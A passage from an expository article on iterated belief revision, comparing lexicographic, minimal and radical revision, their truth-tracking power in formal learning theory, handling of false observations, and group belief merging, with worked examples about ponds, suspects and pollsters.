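| reverse her ordering? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| make any two worlds equally plausible? | No | No | Yes |
| become dogmatic, with her chosen worlds tied for first and all others tied for last? | No | No | Yes |
| get from any ordering to any other with at least two levels? | No | No | Yes |
| return to all worlds tied? | No | No | No |

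Lexicographic and minimal revision can reach the same orderings because both can split a level but never merge two. If every level of the ordering an agent wants lies within one of her present levels, she can reach that ordering by learning the new levels one at a time, from least to most plausible. Each input then lies within a single level of her current ordering, and the two policies give the same result for such inputs.

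Neither policy creates ties, which can be a serious limitation. In an example from *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, exotic red birds are much less plausible than local animals until we hear that a truck full of parrots has crashed nearby, after which the two should be equally plausible. Very radical revision can produce ties because it makes all the worlds where the evidence is false equally plausible. To become dogmatic about A, an agent can first learn "not A", which ties the A-worlds, and then learn A, which makes them the most plausible and ties the rest.

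No policy in the table lets an agent return to having all worlds tied. If all worlds were tied after she learned A, they would all be most plausible, so by Success, A would be true in all of them. But evidence that is true in every world changes nothing under these policies, so the worlds must already have been tied.

Liberatore does not require a policy to have any particular ability, since an application may not need it and another policy can supply it. For example, full meet revision can create ties but cannot always reverse an ordering. An agent who also uses lexicographic revision can turn any ordering into any other that has at least two levels.

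### How the representation limits the policies

The choice of policy also depends on what an agent's state can record. Schwind and colleagues (2026) count two states as equivalent if they lead to the same beliefs after every series of inputs. Under lexicographic or minimal revision, no two different plausibility orderings are equivalent, so both policies use all the information in an ordering, and they need no more than that. If we define minimal revision on ranking functions, two functions that rank the worlds in the same order are equivalent, so the distances between ranks have no effect.

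To compare representations, Schwind and colleagues count how many different states go with the same beliefs. With our usual four worlds, an agent who believes that the animal is a red bird can have any of six orderings without ties, or thirteen if we allow ties. She can have infinitely many ranking functions. They prove that each representation in the following list supports every policy that the earlier ones support, and some that they do not:

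1. orderings without ties
2. plausibility orderings
3. ranking functions
4. rankings that use fractions and need not start at zero
5. a plausibility ordering together with an infinite sequence of zeros and ones

The second and third representations have only one state in which the agent has no opinions. The fourth has infinitely many, so she can lose all her opinions and still be slower to change her mind than she was at first. The fifth supports every possible policy because the sequence can store whatever else she needs for future revisions.

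An agent who adjusts her trust in sources based on experience needs a richer state than a plausibility ordering, or a separate record of her sources. There are only 75 plausibility orderings of four worlds, far too few to record which sources have been right in the past.

### Deciding how far to trust a source

Liberatore treats the choice of policy for each input as a separate problem, but makes some suggestions. The agent could choose based on the source's record, using lexicographic revision for trustworthy sources, minimal revision for plausible but less reliable ones, and refinement for the rest. Or she could start by using minimal revision for every input, and switch to lexicographic revision for information that proves to hold more generally.

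The first suggestion risks being circular, because the agent has to judge a source's record by her own beliefs, which depend on how far she trusted the source before. If she always revises lexicographically by what an expert tells her, the expert will usually seem to have been right. A single record for each source is also too crude. As Rodenhäuser points out, we may trust a mathematician completely about mathematics and not at all about organising daily life. Even if the agent knows exactly how far to trust someone, she has only three policies to choose from, whereas Spohn's degrees of firmness allow finer distinctions.

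She could avoid choosing a policy by making the expert's reliability part of her possible worlds. She would then condition on the expert having said that the animal was not a bird, which she can be sure of. The expert is right in some of the remaining worlds and wrong in others, and she has to rank these worlds in her prior. This means she still has to decide how far to trust the expert, but before she hears the report.

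## Which policies find the truth from true observations

The examples so far test whether an agent's beliefs are reasonable after two or three reports. We can also ask whether her policy would lead her to the truth if she kept receiving evidence. Baltag and colleagues study this question with tools from formal learning theory, which examines when a method of forming hypotheses is guaranteed to reach the right one. They announced their main results in *Belief Revision as a Truth-Tracking Process* (2011) and published the full proofs in 2019. With a suitable prior, conditioning and lexicographic revision find the truth in every problem that any method can solve, but minimal revision fails on some of them.

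### Problems, streams and success

A learning problem consists of a set of worlds and a set of observable propositions. Either set may be countably infinite. Any two worlds must differ in at least one observable, because otherwise we could not tell them apart from any evidence.

Suppose a naturalist wants to know which amphibians live in a pond. She is sure that there are frogs, newts or both, which gives three worlds. The observables are "there are frogs" and "there are newts", and she observes one of them by seeing an animal of that kind. She can't observe "there are no frogs", because there may be frogs she hasn't seen.

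The learner receives an endless data stream, one observation at each step. Baltag and colleagues assume that every observation is true and that every observable true in the actual world appears at least once. Observations can come in any order and repeat any number of times. If the pond has only frogs, the stream is "frogs" repeated forever. If it also has newts, the first newt may not appear until the thousandth step.

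A learning method takes the observations so far and returns a conjecture, which is a set of worlds. It identifies a world in the limit if, on every such stream for that world, the conjecture eventually contains only that world and never changes again. It solves the problem if it identifies every world. E. Mark Gold introduced this standard in 1967 to study how a learner could infer a grammar from examples. The standard sets no deadline, and the learner need not know when she has succeeded. After years of seeing only frogs, the naturalist may correctly believe that there are no newts, but she can't be certain.

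A policy for updating orderings becomes a learning method once we give it a prior ordering and take the most plausible worlds as its conjecture. The policy is universal if, for every problem that some learning method can solve, there is a prior with which the policy solves it. The prior may depend on the problem, but not on which world is actual.

### Finite tell-tales

Some problems have no solution. Suppose a machine prints digits forever, and we want to know how many sevens it will print. The answer may be any whole number from one upwards, or infinity, and the observables are "at least one seven", "at least two sevens" and so on. Suppose also that a method identifies every finite number. If it receives only "at least one seven", it must eventually conjecture that there is exactly one. We then give it "at least two sevens" until it conjectures exactly two, and so on. The resulting stream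 contains every observable, so it is a proper stream for the world with infinitely many sevens, but the method fails in that world because its conjecture never settles.

In 1980, Dana Angluin found a condition that separates solvable problems from unsolvable ones. In the terms used here, a finite tell-tale for a world s is a finite set of observables, all true in s, such that no other world t meets both of these conditions:

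1. Every observable in the set is true in t.
2. Every observable that is true in t is also true in s.

Once the learner has seen the tell-tale for s, she can safely conjecture s. If the actual world is some other world t, some observable is true in t but false in s, so she will eventually observe it and give up s. Without a tell-tale, she might conjecture s when the actual world is one that will never provide evidence against s.

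In the pond, "frogs" is a tell-tale for the world with only frogs, "newts" is one for the world with only newts, and the two observations together are one for the world with both animals. The world with infinitely many sevens has no finite tell-tale. Any finite set of its observables is also true in some world with finitely many sevens, and everything observable in that world is also true in the infinite one.

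Baltag and colleagues prove a version of Angluin's theorem, that a problem is solvable exactly when every world has a finite tell-tale. If every world has one, the learner can solve the problem by listing the worlds and always conjecturing the first world that fits all her observations and whose tell-tale she has seen.

The proof in the other direction uses an idea from Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum. If a method identifies s, then some finite sequence of observations true in s leads it to conjecture s, and no further observations true in s change that conjecture. Otherwise we could construct a stream for s on which the conjecture kept changing, as with the sevens. The observations in this "locking sequence" form a tell-tale for s. To see why, suppose they were all true in another world t, and everything observable in t was also true in s. On a stream for t that began with the locking sequence,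 the method would conjecture s forever, so it would not identify t.

A learner who can't identify the world may still be able to answer a narrower question. For example, we can settle whether the machine will print at least five sevens by answering "no" until we see the fifth. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016) extends the framework to such questions and treats identifying the world as the special case in which each possible answer is a single world.

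### From tell-tales to a prior

Baltag and colleagues construct a prior from tell-tales to prove that conditioning is universal. The basic rule is to put each world s before every other world in which the tell-tale for s is true. In the pond example, this rule puts "frogs only" and "newts only" before "both", but doesn't determine which of the first two comes first.

Suppose the naturalist starts from such a prior and updates by conditioning. She never deletes the actual world, because every observation is true in it. Once she has observed the whole tell-tale for the actual world, she has deleted every world where any part of it is false. The other worlds that remain are all less plausible than the actual world, so from then on it is her single most plausible world.

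The basic rule can be circular if we choose the tell-tales badly. The empty set also counts as a tell-tale for "frogs only" and for "newts only", since neither world's observables include all of another world's. Every world satisfies the empty set, so the rule would put each of these two worlds before the other.

To avoid this, Baltag and colleagues number the worlds and enlarge some of the tell-tales. For each world s, they check every lower-numbered world in which the tell-tale for s is true. If some observable is true in s but false in that world, they add one such observable to the tell-tale. The tell-tale remains finite because there are only finitely many lower-numbered worlds. If the enlarged tell-tale for s is true in a world t, then either t has a higher number than s or every observable true in s is also true in t.

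The rule can therefore no longer produce a circle. Suppose it did, and take the smallest circle, in which each world satisfies the tell-tale for the one before it. The numbers can't rise at every step, so at some step, from s to t, everything observable in s is also true in t. If the circle has more than two worlds, t also satisfies the tell-tale for the world before s, so we could leave out s and get a smaller circle. If it has only two, s satisfies the tell-tale for t, and everything observable in s is true in t, which the definition of a tell-tale rules out.

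The rule therefore gives a consistent partial ordering, which we can extend to a complete ordering without ties. The 2014 preprint by Baltag and colleagues states the rule in the direction given here. The 2019 version prints it in reverse, but its proof needs the preprint's direction.

The same prior works for lexicographic revision, which leads to the same beliefs as conditioning as long as all the observations are true.

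### Why minimal revision is not universal

Suppose the pond has both frogs and newts. The naturalist starts with the prior ordering "frogs only", "newts only", "both", then sees a frog, a newt and another frog.

| Stage | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | frogs only; newts only; both | frogs only; newts only; both | frogs only; newts only; both |
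| After "frogs" | frogs only; both | frogs only; both; newts only | frogs only; newts only; both |
| After "newts" | both | both; newts only; frogs only | newts only; frogs only; both |
| After "frogs" | both | both; frogs only; newts only | frogs only; newts only; both |

Under minimal revision, she forgets the first frog when she sees a newt, just as the minimal reviser in the earlier three-world example forgot true evidence. Baltag and colleagues add that no other prior would help.

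There are thirteen possible priors, and they fall into three overlapping groups:

| Prior | World she fails to identify | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" comes before "frogs only" or ties with it | frogs only | Each "frogs" promotes "both", alone or together with "frogs only". |
| "Both" comes before "newts only" or ties with it | newts only | Each "newts" promotes "both", alone or together with "newts only". |
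| "Both" comes after each of the others | both | Each "frogs" promotes "frogs only", and each "newts" promotes "newts only". |

In the last group, "both" never moves, because each observation is also true in a more plausible world. Depending on the stream, her beliefs either keep switching between the other two worlds or settle on one of them. If all three worlds start out tied, she does identify "both", since observing "frogs" and then "newts" makes it the single most plausible world. The 2019 proof is therefore wrong that a tie would prevent her from identifying "both", but the theorem still holds because she fails to identify the other two worlds.

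Baltag and colleagues trace the failure to the fact that minimal revision leaves the ordering unchanged when the agent already believes the evidence. Boutilier, arguing for the rule, considered this an advantage because it protected conditional beliefs. In the pond example, it means that she still considers "newts only" more plausible than "both" after she has seen a frog.

### Priors with no most plausible world

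The universality theorem needs priors that most work on belief revision excludes. Suppose someone wants to know the fewest moves needed to solve a puzzle. Let s_n be the world where the shortest solution takes n moves, so the puzzle is already solved in s₀. Let p_k be the proposition that some solution takes at most k moves, so p_k is true in s₀, s₁, …, s_k. She observes p_k by finding such a solution. Looking for a shorter one and failing doesn't count as an observation.

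A learner can solve this problem by always conjecturing that the shortest solution found so far is the shortest there is. Every true observable appears in the stream, so she eventually finds the shortest solution and never changes her conjecture again.

But no policy that satisfies the AGM postulates can solve it from a prior with a most plausible world. Suppose s₂₀ is one of her most plausible worlds, and the shortest solution actually takes 25 moves. She may find solutions of 40, 30 and 25 moves, but these are all compatible with a 20-move solution. None of her evidence is surprising, so the postulates require her to keep s₂₀ among her most plausible worlds forever. The same argument applies to any other world, because the shortest solution may always be longer than she first thought.

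The prior that works puts every longer minimum before every shorter one:

… before s₃ before s₂ before s₁ before s₀

The tell-tale rule produces this prior, since {p_n} is a tell-tale for s_n and is also true in every lower-numbered world. When she finds a solution of 30 moves, conditioning deletes every world beyond s₃₀, and s₃₀ becomes the most plausible. If she then finds one of 25 moves, s₂₅ takes its place.

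Before she finds any solution, there is no most plausible world, so we need a more general definition of belief. According to Baltag and colleagues, an agent believes A when there is a world w such that A is true in w and in every world at least as plausible as w:

Believes A ↔ ∃w ∀u (if u ≤ w, then u ∈ A)

If there are most plausible worlds, this is equivalent to the usual definition, because we can choose one of them as w.

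Under the new definition, the agent initially believes for each number n that the shortest solution takes more than n moves, since this is true in s_{n+1} and every more plausible world. She also believes that there is a solution of some finite length. Any finite number of these beliefs can be true together, but there is no world in which they are all true. She loses this odd combination of beliefs as soon as she finds her first solution.

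Spohn's ranking functions can't represent this prior because they always have a most plausible world. Their ranks are ordinal numbers, and any nonempty set of ordinals has a lowest member. An agent who uses Spohn's rule and satisfies the Success postulate is therefore in the same position as other AGM agents who start with a most plausible world.

The difficulty arises only in infinite problems, since a finite ordering always has a first level. It also disappears if the negation of every observable is itself observable. In the puzzle, she could then also receive a proof that no solution takes k moves or fewer. Baltag and colleagues call problems with this property negation-closed, and show that conditioning and lexicographic revision can solve all of them. Any prior that lists the worlds as first, second, third and so on works. Only finitely many worlds then come before the actual one, and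 each differs from it in some observable. Once the agent has learned whether each of these observables is true, the actual world comes first and stays there.

### Where minimal revision succeeds

*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimal revision still solves every problem that finitely many observations can settle conclusively. In such a problem, the learner can wait until she has enough evidence and then make a single guess that is certain to be right.

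These are the problems in which every world has a definite tell-tale, a finite set of observables that are all true in that world and not all true in any other. The pond is not one of them, because every observable that is true when there are only frogs is also true when there are both.

The proof uses a prior on which all worlds are equally plausible. The actual world starts among the most plausible and stays there, since every observation is true in it. In any other world, some member of the actual world's definite tell-tale is false. When the agent observes that member, the other world becomes less plausible than the actual one and remains so. Once the agent has observed the whole definite tell-tale, the actual world is the single most plausible world.

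This argument applies to any policy that satisfies the AGM postulates, not just minimal revision. If all worlds start out tied and every observation is true, the agent is never surprised, so the postulates alone determine her beliefs and all these policies do equally well.

Minimal revision can also succeed when some evidence is surprising. Baccini and colleagues describe a problem in which the worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and two neighbouring worlds share each observable. For example, an animal has its den between two neighbouring posts on an endless road and leaves tracks at both. The agent thinks lower-numbered stretches more plausible, and the den is between posts 2 and 3. If she first sees tracks at post 2, she believes the den is between posts 1 and 2. When she then sees tracks at post 3, she moves to the right answer and stays there.

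Minimal revision can even solve some problems that no finite evidence settles conclusively. If the naturalist knows that there are newts and only wants to know whether there are also frogs, she should start by believing that there are no frogs. She will keep this belief forever if it is true, and give it up for good if she sees a frog. Baccini and colleagues leave open exactly which problems minimal revision can solve.

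Their second positive result is that it solves every finite negation-closed problem. Any two worlds differ in some observable, which is true in one world while its negation is true in the other. So for each rival of the actual world, some observation is true in the actual world and false in the rival. There are finitely many rivals, so taking one such observation for each gives a definite tell-tale. The argument works for any finite problem in which no world's observables are all true in another world, whether or not negations are observable.

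### A faulty example and an infinite one

The result for finite problems conflicts with an example in the 2019 article. Baltag and colleagues state there that minimal revision is not universal on negation-closed problems, and they support this with a problem that has four worlds and three observables:

- p is true in s₂ and s₄.
- q is true in s₃ and s₄.
- r is true in all four worlds.

We can read p as "there are frogs" and q as "there are newts". Then s₁ is a pond with neither, s₂ has only frogs, s₃ has only newts and s₄ has both. Observing r is uninformative. Minimal revision fails on the problem as printed, for the same reason as in the pond with three worlds. But the problem is not negation-closed, because "there are no frogs" and "there are no newts" are not among the observables.

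Once we add them, minimal revision succeeds with a prior that ties all four worlds:

| Actual world | Observations | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | frogs; newts | both and frogs only (tied); newts only and neither (tied) | both; frogs only; newts only and neither (tied) |
| Frogs only | frogs; no newts | both and frogs only (tied); newts only and neither (tied) | frogs only; both; newts only and neither (tied) |
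| Newts only | no frogs; newts | newts only and neither (tied); both and frogs only (tied) | newts only; neither; both and frogs only (tied) |
| Neither | no frogs; no newts | newts only and neither (tied); both and frogs only (tied) | neither; newts only; both and frogs only (tied) |

If the two observations come in the opposite order, the actual world still ends up as the single most plausible world. Every later observation is true in that world, so the agent already believes it and her ordering no longer changes. Repeating the first observation before the second arrives doesn't change this result either.

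The general claim is nevertheless true, because minimal revision fails on some infinite negation-closed problems, though the 2019 article gives no example of one. Baccini and colleagues accept the claim based on earlier work and restrict their own result to finite problems.

Picture an endless row of numbered lamps. The agent observes one lamp at a time and sees whether it is on or off. She considers four kinds of world possible:

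- All the lamps are on.
- All the lamps are off.
- The lamps are on up to some point in the row and off after it.
- The lamps are off up to some point in the row and on after it.

Every observation she can make is true either in the all-on world or in the all-off world. If her prior ranks some other world as less plausible than both, then every observation true in that world is also true in a more plausible one. Minimal revision therefore never promotes the less plausible world, and she can't identify it.

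To avoid this, her prior must make every other world at least as plausible as the less plausible of the all-on and all-off worlds. Suppose the all-on world is the less plausible one, or the two are tied, and all the lamps are in fact on. After any finite number of observations, there is a world where the lamps are on as far as she has looked but go off somewhere beyond. This world started out at least as plausible as the all-on world, and every observation so far is true in it, so whenever minimal revision promoted the all-on world, it promoted this one too. The all-on world is therefore never the single most plausible world, and she can't identify it. If the all-off world is the less plausible of the two, the same argument shows that she can't identify that one.

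Conditioning and lexicographic revision solve the problem with any prior that lists the worlds one after another. If all the lamps are on, for example, only finitely many worlds come before the all-on world, and each has some lamp off. Once the observer has looked at one such lamp for each of those worlds, none of them ranks ahead of the all-on world.

### Which priors work

A universal policy needs only one suitable prior for each solvable problem. Baccini and colleagues also prove that a prior is suitable for conditioning exactly when every world s has a finite set of observables, all true in s, such that s is strictly more plausible than every other world where they are all true. They prove the same condition for lexicographic revision, so the same priors are suitable for both policies. The result covers infinite problems and, with an extra condition, priors that leave some worlds uncompared.

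For minimal revision, they have a characterisation only for finite problems. It amounts to two requirements on each world s:

1. There is an observable that is true in s and has s among the most plausible worlds where it is true.
2. For every other world t that is tied with s, there is such an observable that is false in t.

The second requirement matters because an observation may never be repeated. Suppose a detective knows that one of three people, Anna, Ben and Carl, committed a crime alone. She suspects Anna most, and Ben and Carl equally. In fact Ben did it. She first learns that Carl is innocent. Minimal revision leaves her ordering unchanged, because she already believes that Anna acted alone. Then she learns that Anna is innocent, and Ben and Carl become tied as the most plausible suspects. If all her later evidence confirms that Anna is innocent, they stay tied forever, although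 she once had proof that it wasn't Carl. She would identify Ben if she received the evidence clearing Carl again.

We can use the two characterisations to count the suitable priors in small problems:

| Problem | Possible priors | Suitable for minimal revision | Suitable for conditioning and lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newts certain, frogs possible | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Frogs, newts or both | 13 | 0 | 3 |
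| Three suspects | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| Four ponds, with absences observable | 75 | 1 | 75 |

In the last two problems, every world has a definite tell-tale, so an agent who conditions or revises lexicographically will find the truth whatever prior she starts with. A minimal reviser must start with all the worlds equally plausible to be sure of finding it. If she starts with any opinion, even a correct one, there is some world that she will fail to identify on some stream.

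Any prior that suits minimal revision also suits the other two policies, even in infinite problems. Suppose minimal revision has made s the single most plausible world after some finite series of true observations. Let t be any other world where these observations are all true. If t had been at least as plausible as s in the prior, it would still be, because minimal revision would have promoted t whenever it promoted s. So s must have been more plausible than t in the prior, as conditioning and lexicographic revision require.

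If all the evidence is true and the agent's only aim is to identify the actual world eventually, she therefore has no reason to prefer minimal revision. It may still suit someone with other aims, such as keeping the description of her ordering short. But conditioning and lexicographic revision do not find the truth from every prior. In the pond with three worlds, ten of the thirteen priors are unsuitable for them too. If the naturalist starts out thinking that the pond has both frogs and newts, but it has only frogs, she will never discover her mistake under any of the three policies.

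## Learning with false observations, with statements about beliefs, and in groups

Conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal when a single agent receives only true observations of the world. But people also make mistaken observations, hear statements about their own beliefs, and divide work among themselves.

### Errors and corrections

Baltag and colleagues allow false observations in problems where the negation of every observable is also observable, so that a later observation can correct an earlier one. They call a data stream fair for the actual world if it meets three conditions:

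1. Every observable that is true in the actual world appears at least once.
2. From some step onwards, every observation is true.
3. After every false observation, its negation appears at some later step.

The third condition does not follow from the first, because the negation might have appeared only before the error. Nobody tells the agent which observations are false or when the last error has passed.

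Suppose a pond has frogs but no newts, and the naturalist starts with all four possibilities open. On the first day she mistakes a lizard for a newt. If she conditions on "there are newts", she deletes the actual world, and the later correction, "there are no newts", deletes the remaining worlds. Every error in a fair stream is eventually corrected, so conditioning on a single error always leaves her with no worlds.

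Lexicographic revision handles the error much better. The table compares the results with and without the error, if she sees a frog before she corrects her mistake.

| Stage | With the error | Without the error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | neither; frogs only; newts only; both | neither; frogs only; newts only; both |
| After "newts" (false) | newts only; both; neither; frogs only | no observation |
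| After "frogs" | both; frogs only; newts only; neither | frogs only; both; neither; newts only |
| After "no newts" | frogs only; neither; both; newts only | frogs only; neither; both; newts only |

The error misleads her until the correction arrives. After that, her whole plausibility ordering, not just her beliefs, is the same as if she had never made the error.

This holds for any observation p, whatever comes between p and its negation, because lexicographic revision orders two worlds by the latest input that is true in one and false in the other. "Newts" and "no newts" separate the same pairs of worlds, so once the later one has arrived, the earlier one no longer affects the order of any pair. Baltag and colleagues also prove this by treating a series of lexicographic revisions as a single sorting of the worlds into ranked groups. The extra input p doubles the number of groups, but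 half of them have contradictory descriptions and contain no worlds.

We can therefore remove the errors in a fair stream one by one. After the last correction, the agent has the ordering she would have reached from the true observations alone, which still include every true observable. So lexicographic revision is universal on fair streams for problems where negations are observable. Baccini and colleagues note that the suitable priors are the same as for true data, so the agent needs no special prior to handle errors.

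The guarantee depends heavily on the third condition. Suppose the naturalist first establishes that there are no newts, then mistakes a lizard for one, and from then on sees only frogs. She will believe forever that the pond has both frogs and newts, even if she had established the absence of newts a hundred times before the mistake. The second condition is also demanding. The instrument described earlier, which is wrong one time in a hundred, will almost certainly never stop making errors. An agent who revises lexicographically by its readings will keep adopting false beliefs and giving them up.

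Adding up the evidence, as in Shenoy's version of Spohn's rule, works better with such an instrument, because the true readings eventually outnumber the false ones by any given margin. But it can fail on a fair stream, for example if the naturalist mistakenly reports newts three times and corrects herself only once, since the false reports still outweigh the correction. Adding up the evidence therefore suits an observer who is right more often than not, and lexicographic revision one whose final report on each question is right.

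### Minimal revision loses its guarantee

With true observations, minimal revision solves every finite problem where negations are observable. Baccini and colleagues show that it can fail to do so on fair streams. Their counterexample has four worlds, all equally plausible at the start, and the stream is q, not-p, p, and then not-q forever. We can read p as "there are frogs" and q as "there are newts". The actual pond has only frogs, so the first two observations are false, and the later ones correct them.

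| Stage | Worlds, most plausible first |
|---|---|
| Start | all four tied |
| After "newts" (false) | both and newts only (tied); frogs only and neither (tied) |
| After "no frogs" (false) | newts only; both; frogs only and neither (tied) |
| After "frogs" | both; newts only; frogs only and neither (tied) |
| After "no newts" | frogs only and neither (tied); both; newts only |

Every later observation is "no newts", which she already believes, so her ordering stays the same. She never regains the belief that there are frogs, although nobody has contradicted the report of frogs since she received it. When that report came in, she still believed there were newts, so she promoted only the world with both animals.

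She would have failed even without the false report about frogs. If she had observed "newts", "frogs" and then "no newts" forever, the frogs-only world and the empty pond would still have ended up tied, so a single error can make her fail, even if it is fully corrected. Choosing another prior does not help, because every other prior fails on some stream without errors, and streams without errors also count as fair.

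### Evidence about the agent's own beliefs

Suppose somebody truthfully tells the observer of the strange animal, "You are wrong about whether it is a bird." Smets uses a remark of this kind to explain why an agent may need to revise by a sentence about her own beliefs. The observer knows that she believes the animal is a bird, so she can infer from the remark that it is not.

Once she has changed her mind, she is no longer wrong, and the remark has become false. The Success postulate would require her to believe it anyway. For sentences about beliefs, we can therefore require only that the agent come to believe the sentence was true when she heard it. She also cannot learn this remark a second time, because she now knows it is false. Smets calls such sentences Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

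Other sentences about beliefs can be true every time the agent hears them. Building on their 2009 work, Baltag and Smets (2011) ask in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* whether an agent who starts with finitely many worlds and keeps receiving true sentences of this kind ever stops changing her mind.

In their example, a pollster called Charles believes that Mary will vote Democrat. If she does not, he thinks she is more likely to stay at home than to vote Republican. In fact, she will vote Republican. An informant repeatedly tells him, "Either Mary will vote Republican, or your beliefs about whether she will vote Democrat are wrong." Each time, Charles works out which worlds make the sentence true, given his beliefs at that moment, and revises by that set of worlds.

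| Stage | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Democrat; no vote; Republican | Democrat; no vote; Republican | Democrat; no vote; Republican |
| After the first hearing | no vote; Republican | no vote; Republican; Democrat | no vote; Democrat; Republican |
| After the second hearing | Republican | Republican; Democrat; no vote | Democrat; no vote; Republican |
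| After the third hearing | Republican | Republican; Democrat; no vote | no vote; Democrat; Republican |

Take minimal revision step by step:

1. Charles believes that Mary will vote Democrat. He would be wrong about this if she stayed at home, so the sentence is true in the no-vote world and the Republican world. He promotes the more plausible of the two, the no-vote world.
2. He now believes that she will not vote Democrat. He would be wrong about this only if she did, so the sentence is true in the Democrat world and the Republican world. He promotes the Democrat world and is back where he started.

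He will repeat this cycle for as long as the informant keeps talking, and will never believe the truth, even though the informant never says anything false.

The failure in the pond with frogs, newts or both had the same cause, but keeping the naturalist switching there required two different observations. Here one sentence is enough, because its content changes with Charles's beliefs.

### When beliefs settle but the ordering does not

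If Charles conditions, he must eventually stop changing his mind, because each revision either deletes at least one of his finitely many worlds or changes nothing.

Under lexicographic revision, his beliefs also always settle, as long as every sentence is true when he hears it. The actual world fits every input, so a world that does not fit one becomes less plausible than the actual world, and a world that is already less plausible stays that way. The group of worlds at least as plausible as the actual one can therefore only shrink, and from some point on it stays the same. After that, every world in the group fits every input, since otherwise it would leave the group, so the worlds in it keep their order. The most plausible worlds are always in the group, so his beliefs no longer change.

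The argument fails for minimal revision, because a world that does not fit the input can remain more plausible than the actual one. In the cycle above, the Democrat and no-vote worlds alternate as the most plausible, while the Republican world stays behind both.

Even under lexicographic revision, the worlds less plausible than the actual one may keep changing places forever. Suppose the informant instead says, "If you truthfully learned that Mary won't vote Republican, your belief about whether she votes Democrat would then be wrong." If she will vote Republican, nobody can truthfully tell Charles that she won't, so Baltag and Smets count the sentence as true in that world.

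| Hearing | Worlds where the sentence is true | Ordering afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | no vote; Republican | no vote; Republican; Democrat |
| Second | Republican; Democrat | Republican; Democrat; no vote |
| Third | Republican; no vote | Republican; no vote; Democrat |
| Fourth | Republican; Democrat | Republican; Democrat; no vote |

From the second hearing on, Charles correctly believes that Mary will vote Republican. But each hearing changes what he believes conditional on her not doing so.

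Baltag and Smets show that this cannot happen if the informant repeats a single sentence that mentions only the agent's knowledge and plain beliefs, not her conditional beliefs. Once her plain beliefs stop changing, such a sentence is true in the same worlds each time, so repeating the lexicographic revision changes nothing.

### Do the settled beliefs become true?

Under conditioning or lexicographic revision, an agent who keeps receiving true answers to a series of questions will eventually predict all the remaining answers correctly, even though the beliefs she settles on may be false. Accepting an answer she did not already believe would change her most plausible worlds, and we have just seen that these changes come to an end, though she may never know that she has reached this point.

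If the answers are all true together only in worlds that agree with the actual one on everything her language can express, she ends up believing every truth she can express and nothing false. This holds for any prior because the evidence settles everything she can express, whereas in the pond example it left something open that a suitable prior had to settle.

Baltag and Smets also consider a speaker who tells the agent only truths that she does not yet believe. Under the same two policies, the speaker runs out of such truths after finitely many steps, and the agent then believes every truth she can express. If the speaker tells her only truths that contradict her beliefs, she loses all her false beliefs but may still have no opinion on some questions.

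None of these results holds for minimal revision. Baltag and Smets conclude that the more of her old ordering an agent tries to preserve, the harder it is for her to get closer to the truth, even if everything she hears is true and new to her.

### Groups that share out the evidence

Baltag and Smets asked in *Group belief dynamics under iterated revision* (2009) whether beliefs settle when a whole group hears the same true but uncertain announcements. Gierasimczuk and Skafte (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge*, consider groups whose members receive different evidence. The members start with the same prior, use the same policy and want to identify the same actual world. Every observation is true, and every true observable reaches at least one member. After each step, the group merges its members' orderings into one and conjectures whatever comes first in the merged ordering.

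For conditioning, the group can keep the worlds that all its members still have, in their prior order. Suppose a pond has both frogs and newts, and two naturalists start with the ordering "frogs only", "newts only", "both". One sees only frogs and so believes that there are no newts. The other sees only newts and believes that there are no frogs. Each has deleted the world that the other believes in, so the only world they still share is the true one, "both".

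Gierasimczuk and Skafte prove that this merge always gives the result that a single agent would have reached by conditioning on all the observations. Each member has kept the worlds that fit her own observations, so the shared worlds are those that fit everyone's, and the order of the observations does not affect conditioning. The single-agent guarantee therefore holds in full for the group, with the same priors. The group also has the same weakness, since a false observation by any member removes the actual world from the shared set.

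If the members revise lexicographically, they delete no worlds, so they have to merge the orderings themselves. Two obvious methods fail. Suppose everyone knows that there are newts and starts by believing that there are no frogs, but one member then sees a frog and the others don't. If the merged ordering keeps only the comparisons that all members agree on, it ranks neither the world with frogs nor the world without them above the other. If the group takes a majority vote and most members have seen only newts, they outvote the one who saw the frog. Both methods give a member who has learned nothing as much weight as one who has made a discovery.

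Gierasimczuk and Skafte's own proposal, descendant merge, also uses the shared prior, so the group can tell which comparisons its members have changed. For each pair of worlds:

- If the prior ranks them and at least one member has reversed their order, the merged ordering has the reversed order.
- If the prior leaves them uncompared, the merged ordering ranks them only if some member does and no other member ranks them the opposite way.

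They combine it with a prior that puts one world before another when everything observable in the first is also observable in the second, and leaves all other pairs uncompared. Under this prior, if all observations are true, a member can reverse a pair only by observing something false in the world that came first. She has then ruled that world out, so it makes sense for her to overrule everyone else.

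In the pond with both animals, the prior ranks "frogs only" and "newts only" above "both". The member who has seen frogs moves "both" above "newts only", and the member who has seen newts moves "both" above "frogs only". The merged ordering contains the two reversals, so it ranks "both" first, although neither member believes it.

Gierasimczuk and Skafte conjecture that a group succeeds in this way whenever the problem is solvable, provided it keeps to the prior until some member reverses a pair. The conjecture is false under their definition of the merge. Suppose a pond has one, two or three newts, and the observables are "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three". The prior ranks one newt first, then two, then three. If there are two, some member eventually establishes that there are at least two, which moves the one-newt world behind the others. The merged ordering includes this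 change but drops the prior's preference for two newts over three, because nobody has reversed it. The two-newt and three-newt worlds then both come first forever. The group would get the right answer here if the merge kept every comparison in the prior that nobody has reversed.

Errors make merging even harder. If each member's own stream corrects her errors, lexicographic revision removes their effect before the orderings are merged. But one member may make an error that only another member's stream corrects. Suppose there are newts and no frogs. The first member mistakenly reports a frog, and then the second observes that there are no frogs. A single agent receiving both reports in that order would end up with the right belief. In the group, the first member has reversed the prior, while the second has only confirmed the prior, so descendant merge produces the first member's mistaken belief.

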